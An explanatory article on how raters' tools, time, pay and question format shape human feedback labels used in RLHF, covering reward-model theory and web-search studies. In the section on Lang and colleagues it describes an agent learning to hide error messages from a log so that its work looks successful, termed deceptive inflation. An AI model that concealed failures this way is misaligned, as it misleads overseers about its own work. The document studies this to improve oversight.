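# How raters' tools and time change what human feedback labels measure

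## What a human feedback label records

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of AI outputs. A person, called a rater, reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and records a judgment, called a label. The label may be a score, a choice between two outputs, or "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use labels to train language models, to check the automated systems that now do much of the judging, and to rank competing models. Some raters have only the text on the screen and about a minute. Others may search the web, run code, consult an AI assistant or take an hour. A rater's toolset is everything the rater may use, including time. Changing the toolset can change the label even when the rater and the output stay the same.

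Suppose someone asks a model about the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge west of Edinburgh. The model answers in four smooth sentences, including this one: "Work began in 1882 and took about eight years, and the bridge opened in 1887." The bridge actually opened in 1890.

A rater who only reads the answer will probably mark it correct, because the prose is confident, the decade is nearly right, and few people know the date. This label records how plausible the answer looks to a person with that rater's knowledge; a railway historian might have caught the mistake by reading alone. A rater who searches finds 1890 on several sites and marks the answer wrong. This label records that the answer conflicts with the pages the rater found and trusted. It is usually close to a record of truth, but it is only as accurate as those pages.

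A rater may instead be given one reference page and told to check the answer against it. If the page gives the opening year as 1890, the answer fails. If the page gives no opening date, the answer also fails, and would fail even with the right year. If the page contains the same wrong year, the answer passes. The label records whether the page supports the answer. A rater with an hour but no reference material may reread the sentence, notice that eight years after 1882 is not 1887, and mark the answer wrong without knowing the right date. That label records whether the answer is consistent with itself. The hour would have helped little if the model had written "about five years", because the dates would then have agreed.

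### How developers collect labels and use them

The standard label is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) describes the usual five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for ties, and then reduced the answers to A or B for training. Raters can also score one output at a time, say from 1 to 5, or mark it right or wrong. Ordinary chatbot users give a cruder label when they press thumbs up or thumbs down.

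A pairwise label shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often incorrect. If both answers date a bridge to 1887, the rater still picks one, and the label records which was clearer or more complete.

Labels cover only the outputs people have rated, but training needs scores for millions of new ones. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns to predict raters' labels and can then score any output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built around this model. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect preferences, and fit the reward model to them. They then have the language model produce outputs and adjust it toward those with high predicted scores. This procedure doesn't correct the labels, so if raters passed plausible but wrong dates, a reward model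 that predicts their labels well will pass such dates too.

Evaluators also use human labels to check AI judges, which are models that produce labels in place of human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the common procedure. Several people rate each item in a test set, and the evaluators merge those ratings into one gold label per item, which they treat as correct when they score other labels. They then count how often the judge matches it. Finally, people use labels to rank systems. On the public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare outputs from two models, and the share of comparisons each model wins determines its place on the leaderboard.

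### What people still rate in 2026

AI judges have taken over much of the labelling from human raters, in large part because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. The shift extends to safety testing, as Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes in its model reports of October 2026. In a test of political even-handedness, one Claude model grades another's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests. In a test for misleading behaviour, an AI model reviews about 4,100 simulated sessions.

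People are still part of the process. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a June 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which takes its figures from the company's own risk report. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, so the number of labels is unknown. According to Lambert, nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and AI preferences behind the newest models either. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias and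 AI labels the reverse, which is a reason to keep buying some human labels even though they are expensive. How low the human bias is depends on what the raters had in front of them.

Human labels are now also used to check AI labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used an AI judge to label all the responses and an expert to label 320 of them. On the central category, the judge and the expert agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts, compared on 100 of the responses, reached 0.54. The judge agreed with an expert about as well as the two experts agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high.

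Checking a result with human raters sometimes changes its size. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the newly trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the old one in 13.3%. Human raters, who were non-experts in a small study, favoured the new model in 50.7% and the old one in 8.7%, and called most of the rest ties. They confirmed the direction of the gain but were much less sure that either model's response was better.

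The number of human labels such a check needs depends on how well the AI ratings predict the human ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the human ratings as the quantity to estimate and the AI ratings as cheap auxiliary data. If the AI ratings account for 70% of the variance in the human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. Adding more AI ratings helps less and less, and cannot reduce the number of human ratings needed below 60. The saving disappears when the AI judge is poor. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, the AI judges accepted so many wrong outputs that large volumes of their labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

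A few dozen human labels may now anchor thousands of automatic ones, so a flaw in how people made those few labels affects the whole estimate. Developers document little of how people produce these labels. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that most major RLHF papers do not report how much their raters agreed.

### Error, bias and a change of construct

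The quality that a label is supposed to measure is its construct. Truth, support by a source and user satisfaction are different constructs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and apply it to the word "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Asking each rater the same question twice will not reveal this difference, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer both times. Similarly, the four raters of the bridge answer might all tick "correct", but one would mean that the answer is plausible, another that it agrees with the web, another that a page supports it, and another that it is internally consistent.

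How raters interpret a question depends on more than their tools. The rating protocol consists of the tools, the question, the instructions, the pay and the method of combining labels. Within a protocol, a new tool can affect the labels in three ways, which call for different responses.

A tool can reduce random error. Raters slip, guess and lose attention, and if these mistakes fall evenly in both directions, averaging labels from enough raters removes them. With a calculator to prevent arithmetic slips, the developer doesn't have to buy more labels to average them out.

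Better tools or more time can remove a bias, which is an error in the same direction across raters. Collecting more labels does not remove it. If a hundred raters find a wrong answer such as 1887 plausible, they will outvote the one who knows better, and the majority label will be wrong despite its high statistical confidence.

Giving raters a reference page can also change what their labels measure. Raters may stop judging whether the answer is true and start judging whether the page supports it. The labels then change, even if neither the old set nor the new one contains mistakes. The developer has to decide which question raters were meant to answer.

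Actual data mix random and systematic errors. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and the mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Slips that fell evenly on both sides would have left the mean roughly unchanged, so what looked like noise was skewed in one direction.

The obvious way to judge a tool is to measure how often raters agree with gold labels, with and without the tool. Suppose agreement rises from 70% to 85% when raters can search. That result is useful, but any of the three effects could have caused it. The last effect is possible because search may simply have led the raters to answer the same question as the people who made the gold labels, who also had a set of tools. Now suppose there are 100 answers, each with one date and a reference page, and the raters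 never make a mistake.

| Date in the answer | Same date on the page? | Number of answers | Rater who searches | Rater who has only the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 70 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Right | No | 15 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Wrong | Yes | 5 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Wrong | No | 10 | Rejects | Rejects |

If experts with free use of the web made the gold labels, the searching rater scores 100% and the page-only rater 80%. If experts made them from the page alone, the searching rater scores 80% and the page-only rater 100%. A team using the second set would conclude that web search lowers raters' accuracy by 20 points, even though search had let them answer a different question perfectly.

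Distinguishing random error, bias and a change in the construct being measured takes further data. Repeat judgments by the same raters with the same tools show how much of the variation is random. Mistakes that lean in one direction suggest bias. Detecting a changed construct requires checking which items' labels flipped, or scoring the labels against gold labels from more than one protocol.

A "gold" label doesn't always come from a human expert, either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the "gold-standard judge" is gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model. That is a sensible choice for a controlled experiment, but accuracy in that paper means agreement with gpt-oss-120b. Kim assumes that human ratings are the gold standard for some well-defined construct, and warns that high agreement between people and an AI judge does not show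 that they are rating the same construct.

### When only the form of the question changes

The format of a rating task can change the results even when raters' tools stay the same. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students rate 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in two formats: scoring single responses from 1 to 5, and choosing between two responses. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, a student's two verdicts on a pair matched 60% of the time. Two different students using the same format matched 54% to 59% of the time, so changing the format changed the labels about as much as changing the rater.

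Most of the mismatches between the two formats involved a tie in one and a preference in the other, and only about 12% were outright reversals. The students also did each format only once, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves if the format had stayed the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things, which is consistent with their data but not established by it. The pairs on which students disagreed badly with one another in one format were mostly not the pairs that divided them in the other, which is a stronger hint that the tasks differ.

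Showing translators two translations at once seems more like a way to reduce random error. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to mark errors in one translation at a time, and then in two translations side by side. For English to German, agreement between translators rose from 0.23 to 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale. When both translations contained the same error, the translators marked it in the same place 79% of the time, up from 45%. The ranking of the translation systems stayed stable, as it should if the change reduced noise. But from Chinese to English, the translators also caught more accuracy errors side by side, so they may have been missing some when they saw one translation at a time.

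Model rankings can differ between rating methods. In a small comparison by Popp, Keck and colleagues, *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under all four quantitative methods, but the order of Llama 2 and Luminous between them varied. Each method had its own group of only five raters, so differences between the raters may explain the change as easily as differences between the methods.

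AI judges are sensitive to format as well. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features flipped the judges' preferences far more often in pairwise comparisons than when they scored each response alone. The judges also did not call ties between responses of equal quality.

Forcing raters to choose one answer can distort the gold labels. A rater who thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable readings of a comment still has to pick one, and the gold label doesn't record that the other also seemed reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge they selected with the usual validation against forced-choice labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

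If an experiment gives raters a search engine and also changes the question from "which is better?" to "is this correct?", its result reflects both changes. To attribute a difference in labels to the tool, researchers have to keep the question, the instructions, the pay and the method of combining labels the same.

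## A model of how information enters a label

A rater's choice between two answers depends on what the rater values and what they believe about the answers. Tools mostly change the beliefs. A short formula separates values from beliefs and shows how much a search should change a label.

The standard choice model gives each output a number, G, for its value to the rater. The probability that the rater picks output A over output B is

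P(A over B) = σ(β × (G(A) − G(B)))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when the two outputs have equal value. The number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. At β = 2, the rater chooses the better output 73% of the time if its value is higher by 0.5, and 88% of the time if its value is higher by 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. AI researchers call a rater who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

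Reward-model training uses the formula in reverse, to infer G from win rates. If A wins 73% of its comparisons with B, and β is 2, then G(A) must exceed G(B) by 0.5. Enough comparisons determine every value up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which output is best. But this works only if the rater can see everything that G depends on.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that assumption. Take the answer about the Forth Bridge with the wrong opening year. The rater observes four sentences on a screen, but not whether the date in them is right. From the sentences the rater forms a belief, say a 70% probability that the date is right. The rater then averages over the possibilities. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this answer looks worth 0.7. Lang and colleagues call that average G_obs, the value of an output as judged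 from an observation of it:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

In this formula, s is the output with all its properties, O(s) is what the rater observes of it, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater then gives to each possibility s′. The sum is over all s′. The rater's choices follow the standard formula with G_obs in place of G. The usual way of training a reward model assumes the rater saw everything, so the model learns G_obs, even with unlimited data. In the paper, s is a whole sequence of events, such as an AI agent installing software, and a single answer is the simplest case.

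Tools enter the formula through O and B. A search adds web pages to what the rater observes, and the pages change the rater's belief. G stays fixed because the rater wants a correct date both before and after the search. The formula can represent a reduction in random slips as a larger β and the removal of a bias as a better belief. It cannot represent a change of construct, which would require a different G.

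Lang and colleagues also leave out anything that happens after the rater has judged. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback given with hindsight, distinguishes hidden information from misprediction. A person can read all of a shopping recommendation and learn only after buying the product that the recommendation was bad.

### The same pair with and without search

Suppose correctness is worth 1, answer B's more fluent prose adds 0.3, and β = 2. Without search, the rater finds B slightly more believable than A. If the rater searches, they find pages that support A and contradict B.

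| Rater | Belief that A is correct | Belief that B is correct | G_obs of A | G_obs of B | A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 31% |
| With search | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 75% |

The gap is −0.4 in the first row, and σ(2 × −0.4) is 0.31. In the second row it is 0.55, and σ(2 × 0.55) is 0.75. The rater likes fluent prose equally in both rows. If A is correct and B is wrong, a rater who knew this for certain would choose A 80% of the time, so the search has supplied most of the missing information.

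Making raters more careful without changing their beliefs, by doubling β to 4, would instead lower A's share from 31% to 17%, because they would follow a mistaken belief more consistently. When a new tool moves the majority from one answer to the other, less noise therefore cannot fully explain the change.

Now suppose that half the labels come from raters who searched and half from raters who did not, and that the dataset doesn't record which. A wins 53% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to that figure puts A ahead by only 0.06. This near-tie describes neither group, because the searchers favour A by 0.55 and the other raters favour B by 0.4. The result also depends on the mix. If only a quarter of the labels came from searchers, A would win 42% and the reward model would score B higher, even though no rater had changed their mind.

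Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a factor the learner cannot see affects the choices, standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win, averaged over the alternatives and over the hidden factor. Whether the rater searched is one such factor.

Averaging wins is different from averaging values, and the difference matters most when a search uncovers something serious. Suppose the searchers had found a dangerous error in B, so that they favoured A by 5 instead of 0.55. They would choose A almost every time, but because their share of choices for A cannot exceed 100%, the pooled share would rise only to about 65%. The reward model would put A ahead by 0.32, whereas the average of the two groups' gaps would be 2.3.

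### What training on such labels rewards

RLHF adjusts a model's policy, the probabilities of its different outputs. J is the average true value of a policy's outputs, and J_obs is the average value they appear to have. Developers want a high J, but training on these labels raises J_obs.

A policy can make J_obs exceed J in two ways, and Lang and colleagues define a failure for each. An output's overestimation error is the amount by which the rater overvalues it, or zero if the rater doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the rater undervalues it, or zero if the rater doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with another policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A policy shows overjustification, compared with another policy, if its average underestimation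 error is lower and its true value is also lower.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. If the rater is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, training favours hiding the errors over installing the software properly, which is deceptive inflation. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long, detailed log that the rater would prefer not to read. This is overjustification, because the rater's estimate is more accurate but the result is worse.

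Their theorem shows that these failures are unavoidable when one rater with fixed values chooses according to G_obs, what happened fully determines what the rater observes, and the learner has unlimited comparisons but wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything. Under these conditions, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look best.

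The proof uses the fact that, for any output, overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's outputs, the difference between the two errors equals J_obs − J. Suppose the truly best policy has a J of 0.8 and a J_obs of 0.7, while the best-looking policy has a J of 0.6 and a J_obs of 0.9. The difference is −0.1 for the truly best policy and 0.3 for the best-looking one. That increase of 0.4 can come only from more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation along with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation along with a lower J is overjustification.

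The theorem establishes the direction of the failure but not its size, which could be trivial. Experiments in which trained language models exploit raters' limits are better evidence of its size. People also don't actually choose by this formula. Lang and colleagues regard it as an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. A dataset that mixes searchers and non-searchers breaks another condition, because different raters then observe different things for the same output.

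The gap between J_obs and J disappears in one case, when the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about probabilities. The rater still cannot see everything, and so overvalues some outputs and undervalues others, but the errors cancel out. This is hard to maintain during training, because the policy changes while the collected labels stay the same. For example, a rater may be right to give a fluent answer from today's model a 70% chance of being correct. If training then makes the answers more fluent without making them more accurate, 70% becomes too high.

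### Recovering the rater's values

A developer who knew what each rater believed could try to work back from the labels to G. Return to answers A and B, and suppose the developer knows β and all four beliefs, but not that correctness is worth 1 and fluency 0.3. Call these two unknown values c and f. Raters without search think A is less likely to be correct by 0.1, and their 31% implies a gap of −0.4, so

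−0.1c − f = −0.4

The true values satisfy this equation. So do c = 0 and f = 0.4, which describe a rater who doesn't care about truth, and c = −1 and f = 0.5, which describe one who prefers errors. More labels from the same raters on the same pair would not rule any of these out. The searchers' labels add a second equation:

0.85c − f = 0.55

The two equations have one solution, c = 1 and f = 0.3. Labels from two toolsets are more useful here than labels from either alone, provided the dataset records which toolset the rater used for each label. The pooled figure of 53% does not contain this information.

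Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the learner knows the rater's beliefs and has unlimited comparisons, the labels determine G up to a constant and a remainder called the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to G that leave the expected value of every observation the same. If a clean installation and one with concealed errors always produce the same log, the labels determine only a weighted average of their values. A learner could raise the value of the bad one, lower the value of the good one to compensate, and still predict every label. In some cases, a G that fits the labels leads to a worse policy than training on G_obs.

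Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four toy settings with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the learner's assumptions about the rater's beliefs causes only a limited error in G. If the developer in the example thought raters without search gave B a 65% chance of being correct, when the true figure was 70%, the solution would be c = 1.06 and f = 0.35.

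However, nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security vulnerability. In one example, a rater scores four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater never believes that a vulnerability is present, the scores contain no information about how bad one would be, and a G that rewards vulnerabilities fits the scores perfectly. The paper then adds a fifth block, in which the rater does spot the vulnerability. The score for that block determines the value of the feature, even though the rater still misses the vulnerability in the earlier block.

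The example suggests that tools don't have to help raters catch every instance of a flaw, as long as raters sometimes recognise each kind of flaw that can occur and the developer knows what they believed in the other cases. The second condition is harder to meet. Lang and Forré propose using an AI model's internal representations to stand in for the features. To imitate the rater's beliefs, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is entirely theoretical. It is unclear whether a model that imitates a person's answers also has the person's blind spots in its internal representations.

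### Tools available and tools used

Giving raters a search engine changes what they can observe, but it changes their beliefs in the formula only if they use it. Suppose every rater comparing answers A and B can search, but raters do so in only 20% of comparisons. If those comparisons are a random sample, A wins 40% overall. The labels would still favour B, even though the developer would describe the raters as having web search. Raters would have to search in about 43% of comparisons for A to win half of them.

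An experiment that offers search to only one group therefore measures the effect of the offer, which may be much smaller than the effect of searching. In this example, the offer moves A's share by 9 points, and an actual search moves it by 44.

Whether a rater checks depends partly on pay. Suppose a rater earns a $1.50 bonus for a correct label, and a check would raise the chance of being correct from 0.7 to 0.9. The check is worth 0.2 × $1.50, or $0.30. If it takes five minutes and the rater's time is worth $12 an hour, it costs $1. A rater who wants to earn as much as possible will skip it. To make the check worthwhile, the developer would have to raise the bonus above $5 or shorten the check to under 90 seconds. If the developer can verify only one label in ten and pays the bonus only on those, the check is worth just three cents, or nine seconds of the rater's time.

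The calculation also depends on how accurate raters think they already are. Someone who feels 85% sure expects the same check to add only 5 percentage points, worth 7.5 cents or about 22 seconds. That confidence may be misplaced, especially when a wrong answer is plausible. Raters will tend to check answers that look doubtful and accept those that look right, so a tool may leave the most convincing errors in the labels.

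Some raters check anyway, out of conscientiousness or curiosity. Checking loses money for raters paid per label, but not for raters paid by the hour with no quota. Two projects that give raters the same search engine can therefore produce different labels if they pay differently.

### When more information can hurt

Even if checking took no time or effort, it might not improve a rater's judgment. Statisticians have long asked whether more information can ever make decisions worse, and the American mathematician David Blackwell gave the classic answer in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) surveys his work.

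An information source B is a garbling of another source A if someone with A could produce B from it by discarding detail or adding random noise. Blackwell's theorem, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it, is that B is a garbling of A exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker can do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision. A Bayesian decision-maker updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the option with the highest expected value. Half of the theorem is easy to see, because if B is a garbling of A, someone with A can always produce B and act as someone with B would, and so can do at least as well.

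*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, gives the example that seeing two things is more informative than seeing only one of them. An ideal rater who reads an answer and also searches should therefore do at least as well, on average, as one who only reads. The theorem does not rank every pair of toolsets. A reference page and a calculator each supply something the other lacks, so which is better depends on the answer being judged. The theorem guarantees that ideal raters do at least as well by their own goals, but their labels may not be truer, because one such goal may be to match gold labels that contain errors.

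Real raters can do worse with more information if they misjudge how reliable it is. Suppose that 70% of answers are correct, and that a rater who can't tell which ones are correct gets 70% of labels right by accepting every answer. The rater then gets a search tool whose top result points to the right verdict 60% of the time, whether the answer is correct or not. When that result contradicts an answer, the answer is still 61% likely to be correct. An ideal rater therefore keeps accepting every answer and stays at 70%, while a rater who always follows the top result drops to 60%.

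If the tool is right 80% of the time, both raters reach 80% accuracy, because following its result is now the best policy. Information doesn't make the ideal rater less accurate, but only because that rater knows when to ignore it. Experiments are needed to measure how often real searches mislead people.

A rater who weighs the evidence perfectly can still make more errors when given more of it if the final choice is noisy, as in the standard formula. Suppose β = 2 and a summary shows that A is better than B by 2 on average. The rater picks A 98% of the time. A detailed report then shows that the true gap is 1.25 in half of such cases and 2.75 in the other half. A is the better choice either way, so the detail cannot improve the decision. But the rater now picks A in only 92% of the cases with the smaller gap and in 99.6% of the rest, which raises the overall error rate from 1.8% to 4%.

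In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps, when that person's choices have this kind of noise. They conclude that if complete information would make those choices worse, the assistant may do best by withholding some of it.

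## When raters can search the web

With open search, a rater can check a claim against web pages instead of relying on memory. This works well for facts such as the year the Forth Bridge opened, but less well when pages disagree or few exist. Two raters using the same search engine can also see different pages when checking the same answer, because each decides what to type, which result to open, whether to trust it and when to stop. In the model above, these decisions determine O, what the rater observes.

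### From query to verdict

A search query that repeats a claim tends to return pages that repeat it. For example, a rater checking the false claim that the Forth Bridge opened in 1887 might search for "Scottish railway bridge opened 1887". The rater will find the Tay Bridge, which did open that year, and a rater in a hurry may take this as confirmation. Searching for "Forth Bridge opening date" would expose the error.

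In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) recorded what people typed into Google to check false or misleading news articles, and which sites came up. They counted a news site as unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. About 9% of queries copied the article's headline or web address. Of those, 77% returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. When the original article was excluded from the results, the figures fell to 57% and 18%.

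One of the articles warned of an "engineered famine" resulting from lockdowns and vaccine mandates. None of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets were unlikely to use the phrase, so searching for it led people to the outlets that did. Researchers call a topic or phrase a data void when a search engine has little credible material to return for it.

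After searching, raters must choose which result to open. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had about 600 American crowd workers judge politicians' statements and give a link supporting each verdict. Only about 15% of the links were the top search result, so the workers were not simply taking the first one. But none of them went past the first page, so the search engine's ranking limited what they could learn.

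Skilled searchers spend longer on the list of results before opening a link. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates search the web. One task was to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teacher tenure in California. One fact-checker read the results page for nearly 20 seconds, skipped the first three links, which all came from the group behind the lawsuit, and opened Wikipedia and three news reports. One student found the same name 16 seconds sooner, on a site that a teachers' union had created, and accepted it without checking. Both answers were right, so a label would not distinguish them. On a scale from 0 to 4 that gave credit for reliable sources and cross-checking, the fact-checkers averaged 3.6, the historians 2.4 and the students 2.3.

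A rater who opens a web page has to decide whether to believe it. Wineburg and McGrew gave participants up to five minutes each on the websites of two American organisations of children's doctors. One was the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the other was the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but five of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College.

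The fact-checkers left the College's page after about half a minute, on average, to see what other sites wrote about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. Most of the historians and students judged the College by its own page. Seven historians commented on the article's references, mostly as a reason to trust it, although two of the ten were to Yahoo News blogs and one was to an online dictionary.

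The study was small, and its tasks favoured people whose job is to ask who is behind a website. Two of the historians searched much as the fact-checkers did. Still, everyone had the same laptop and web access, so you could not have predicted who did well from the tools they had.

A rater also has to decide when to stop searching. Suppose a rater gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a supporting page is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. One such page raises the probability to 80%, and three independent ones raise it to 98%. If two of the pages copied the third, the probability should stay at 80%, but a rater who only counts pages will feel 98% sure. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality outlets often reuse each other's stories.

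Sticking with the wrong source can be just as unhelpful. One historian spent nearly three of the lawsuit task's five minutes reading a court document that did not include the funder's name.

### Searching can make false news more believable

Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments between 2019 and 2021 on how searching affects belief in news. They selected the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets across the political spectrum. Americans judged whether each article's central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the gold label. The researchers asked the people who searched to find evidence from another source and paste in a link to the best evidence they found.

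The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of articles that people rated true.

| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and a separate control group | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As in study 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
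| 5 | Searchers and a separate control group, with Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every study. In study 1, the share of false articles that people rated true rose from about 30% to 36%. The effects were modest, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations, but a developer would expect giving raters a search engine to have the opposite effect. The effect was largest in study 5, and Aslett and colleagues suspect this is because participants had to search to receive full payment. That fits the earlier distinction between offering raters a tool and getting them to use it.

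In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one "true" changed to "false or misleading". Nobody in that study judged an article twice without searching, so some of these changes may be random. But there is no obvious reason for random changes to favour "true".

The quality of the search results may explain much of the effect. In study 5, 38% of people who checked a false article saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who checked a true one. Searchers who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable sites believed false articles more often than the control group, by 0.29 standard deviations. Searchers who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as the control group. But the researchers could not assign search results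 at random. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to get poor results, and they may also have been easier to mislead.

Uneven dropout is a reason to be careful with these results. In study 5, 62% of the searching group dropped out after entering the survey, compared with 20% of the control group, partly because the searchers' browser extension was awkward to use. Those who finished were similar in age, education and other recorded traits, but they may have differed in patience or in how they search.

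The instructions also told people who found no trusted source to use the most relevant evidence from any source, even one they distrusted. That could have pushed them toward bad pages, but another experiment with different wording produced similar effects. People in the control groups who chose to search were also more likely to believe false articles.

The gold labels are a more serious concern because the fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately (0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa scale for more than two raters). When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the search effect was weaker. It was still in the same direction, but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with a contested label.

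### Why a similar experiment favoured search

Resnick and colleagues (2023) reached a more encouraging result in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. They had liberal and conservative crowd workers judge 374 news-like articles under three conditions. In the first, workers skimmed an article for about a minute and then rated it. In the second, they also searched for up to five minutes and submitted a link to the best evidence they found. In the third, they reviewed links that the searchers had collected instead of searching themselves.

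Searching the web and reviewing links each reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Searching brought the ratings closest to those of journalists. With search, a panel of 16 or more crowd workers matched another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did. Part of that advantage comes from averaging more ratings.

Fact-checks take time to appear, but the age of the articles alone doesn't explain the difference from Aslett's results, and neither does the choice of articles. The 374 articles included some from the pool Aslett's team had collected, and the crowd workers rated those in March 2020, around the time study 3 began. Yet study 3 found that searching increased belief in false articles.

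The outcome measures explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. Aslett and colleagues' main finding concerns only how often individuals believe false or misleading articles. Resnick and colleagues measured how closely a panel's ratings follow journalists' ratings across all the articles, including the true ones. Search can make the first measure worse and the second better. In Aslett and colleagues' study 5, belief in false articles rose by 10.7 points, but belief in true articles rose by 15.0, so the gap between them widened by 4.3 points. A correlation with journalists' ratings would not be affected by the general rise in belief, but it would improve as the gap widened.

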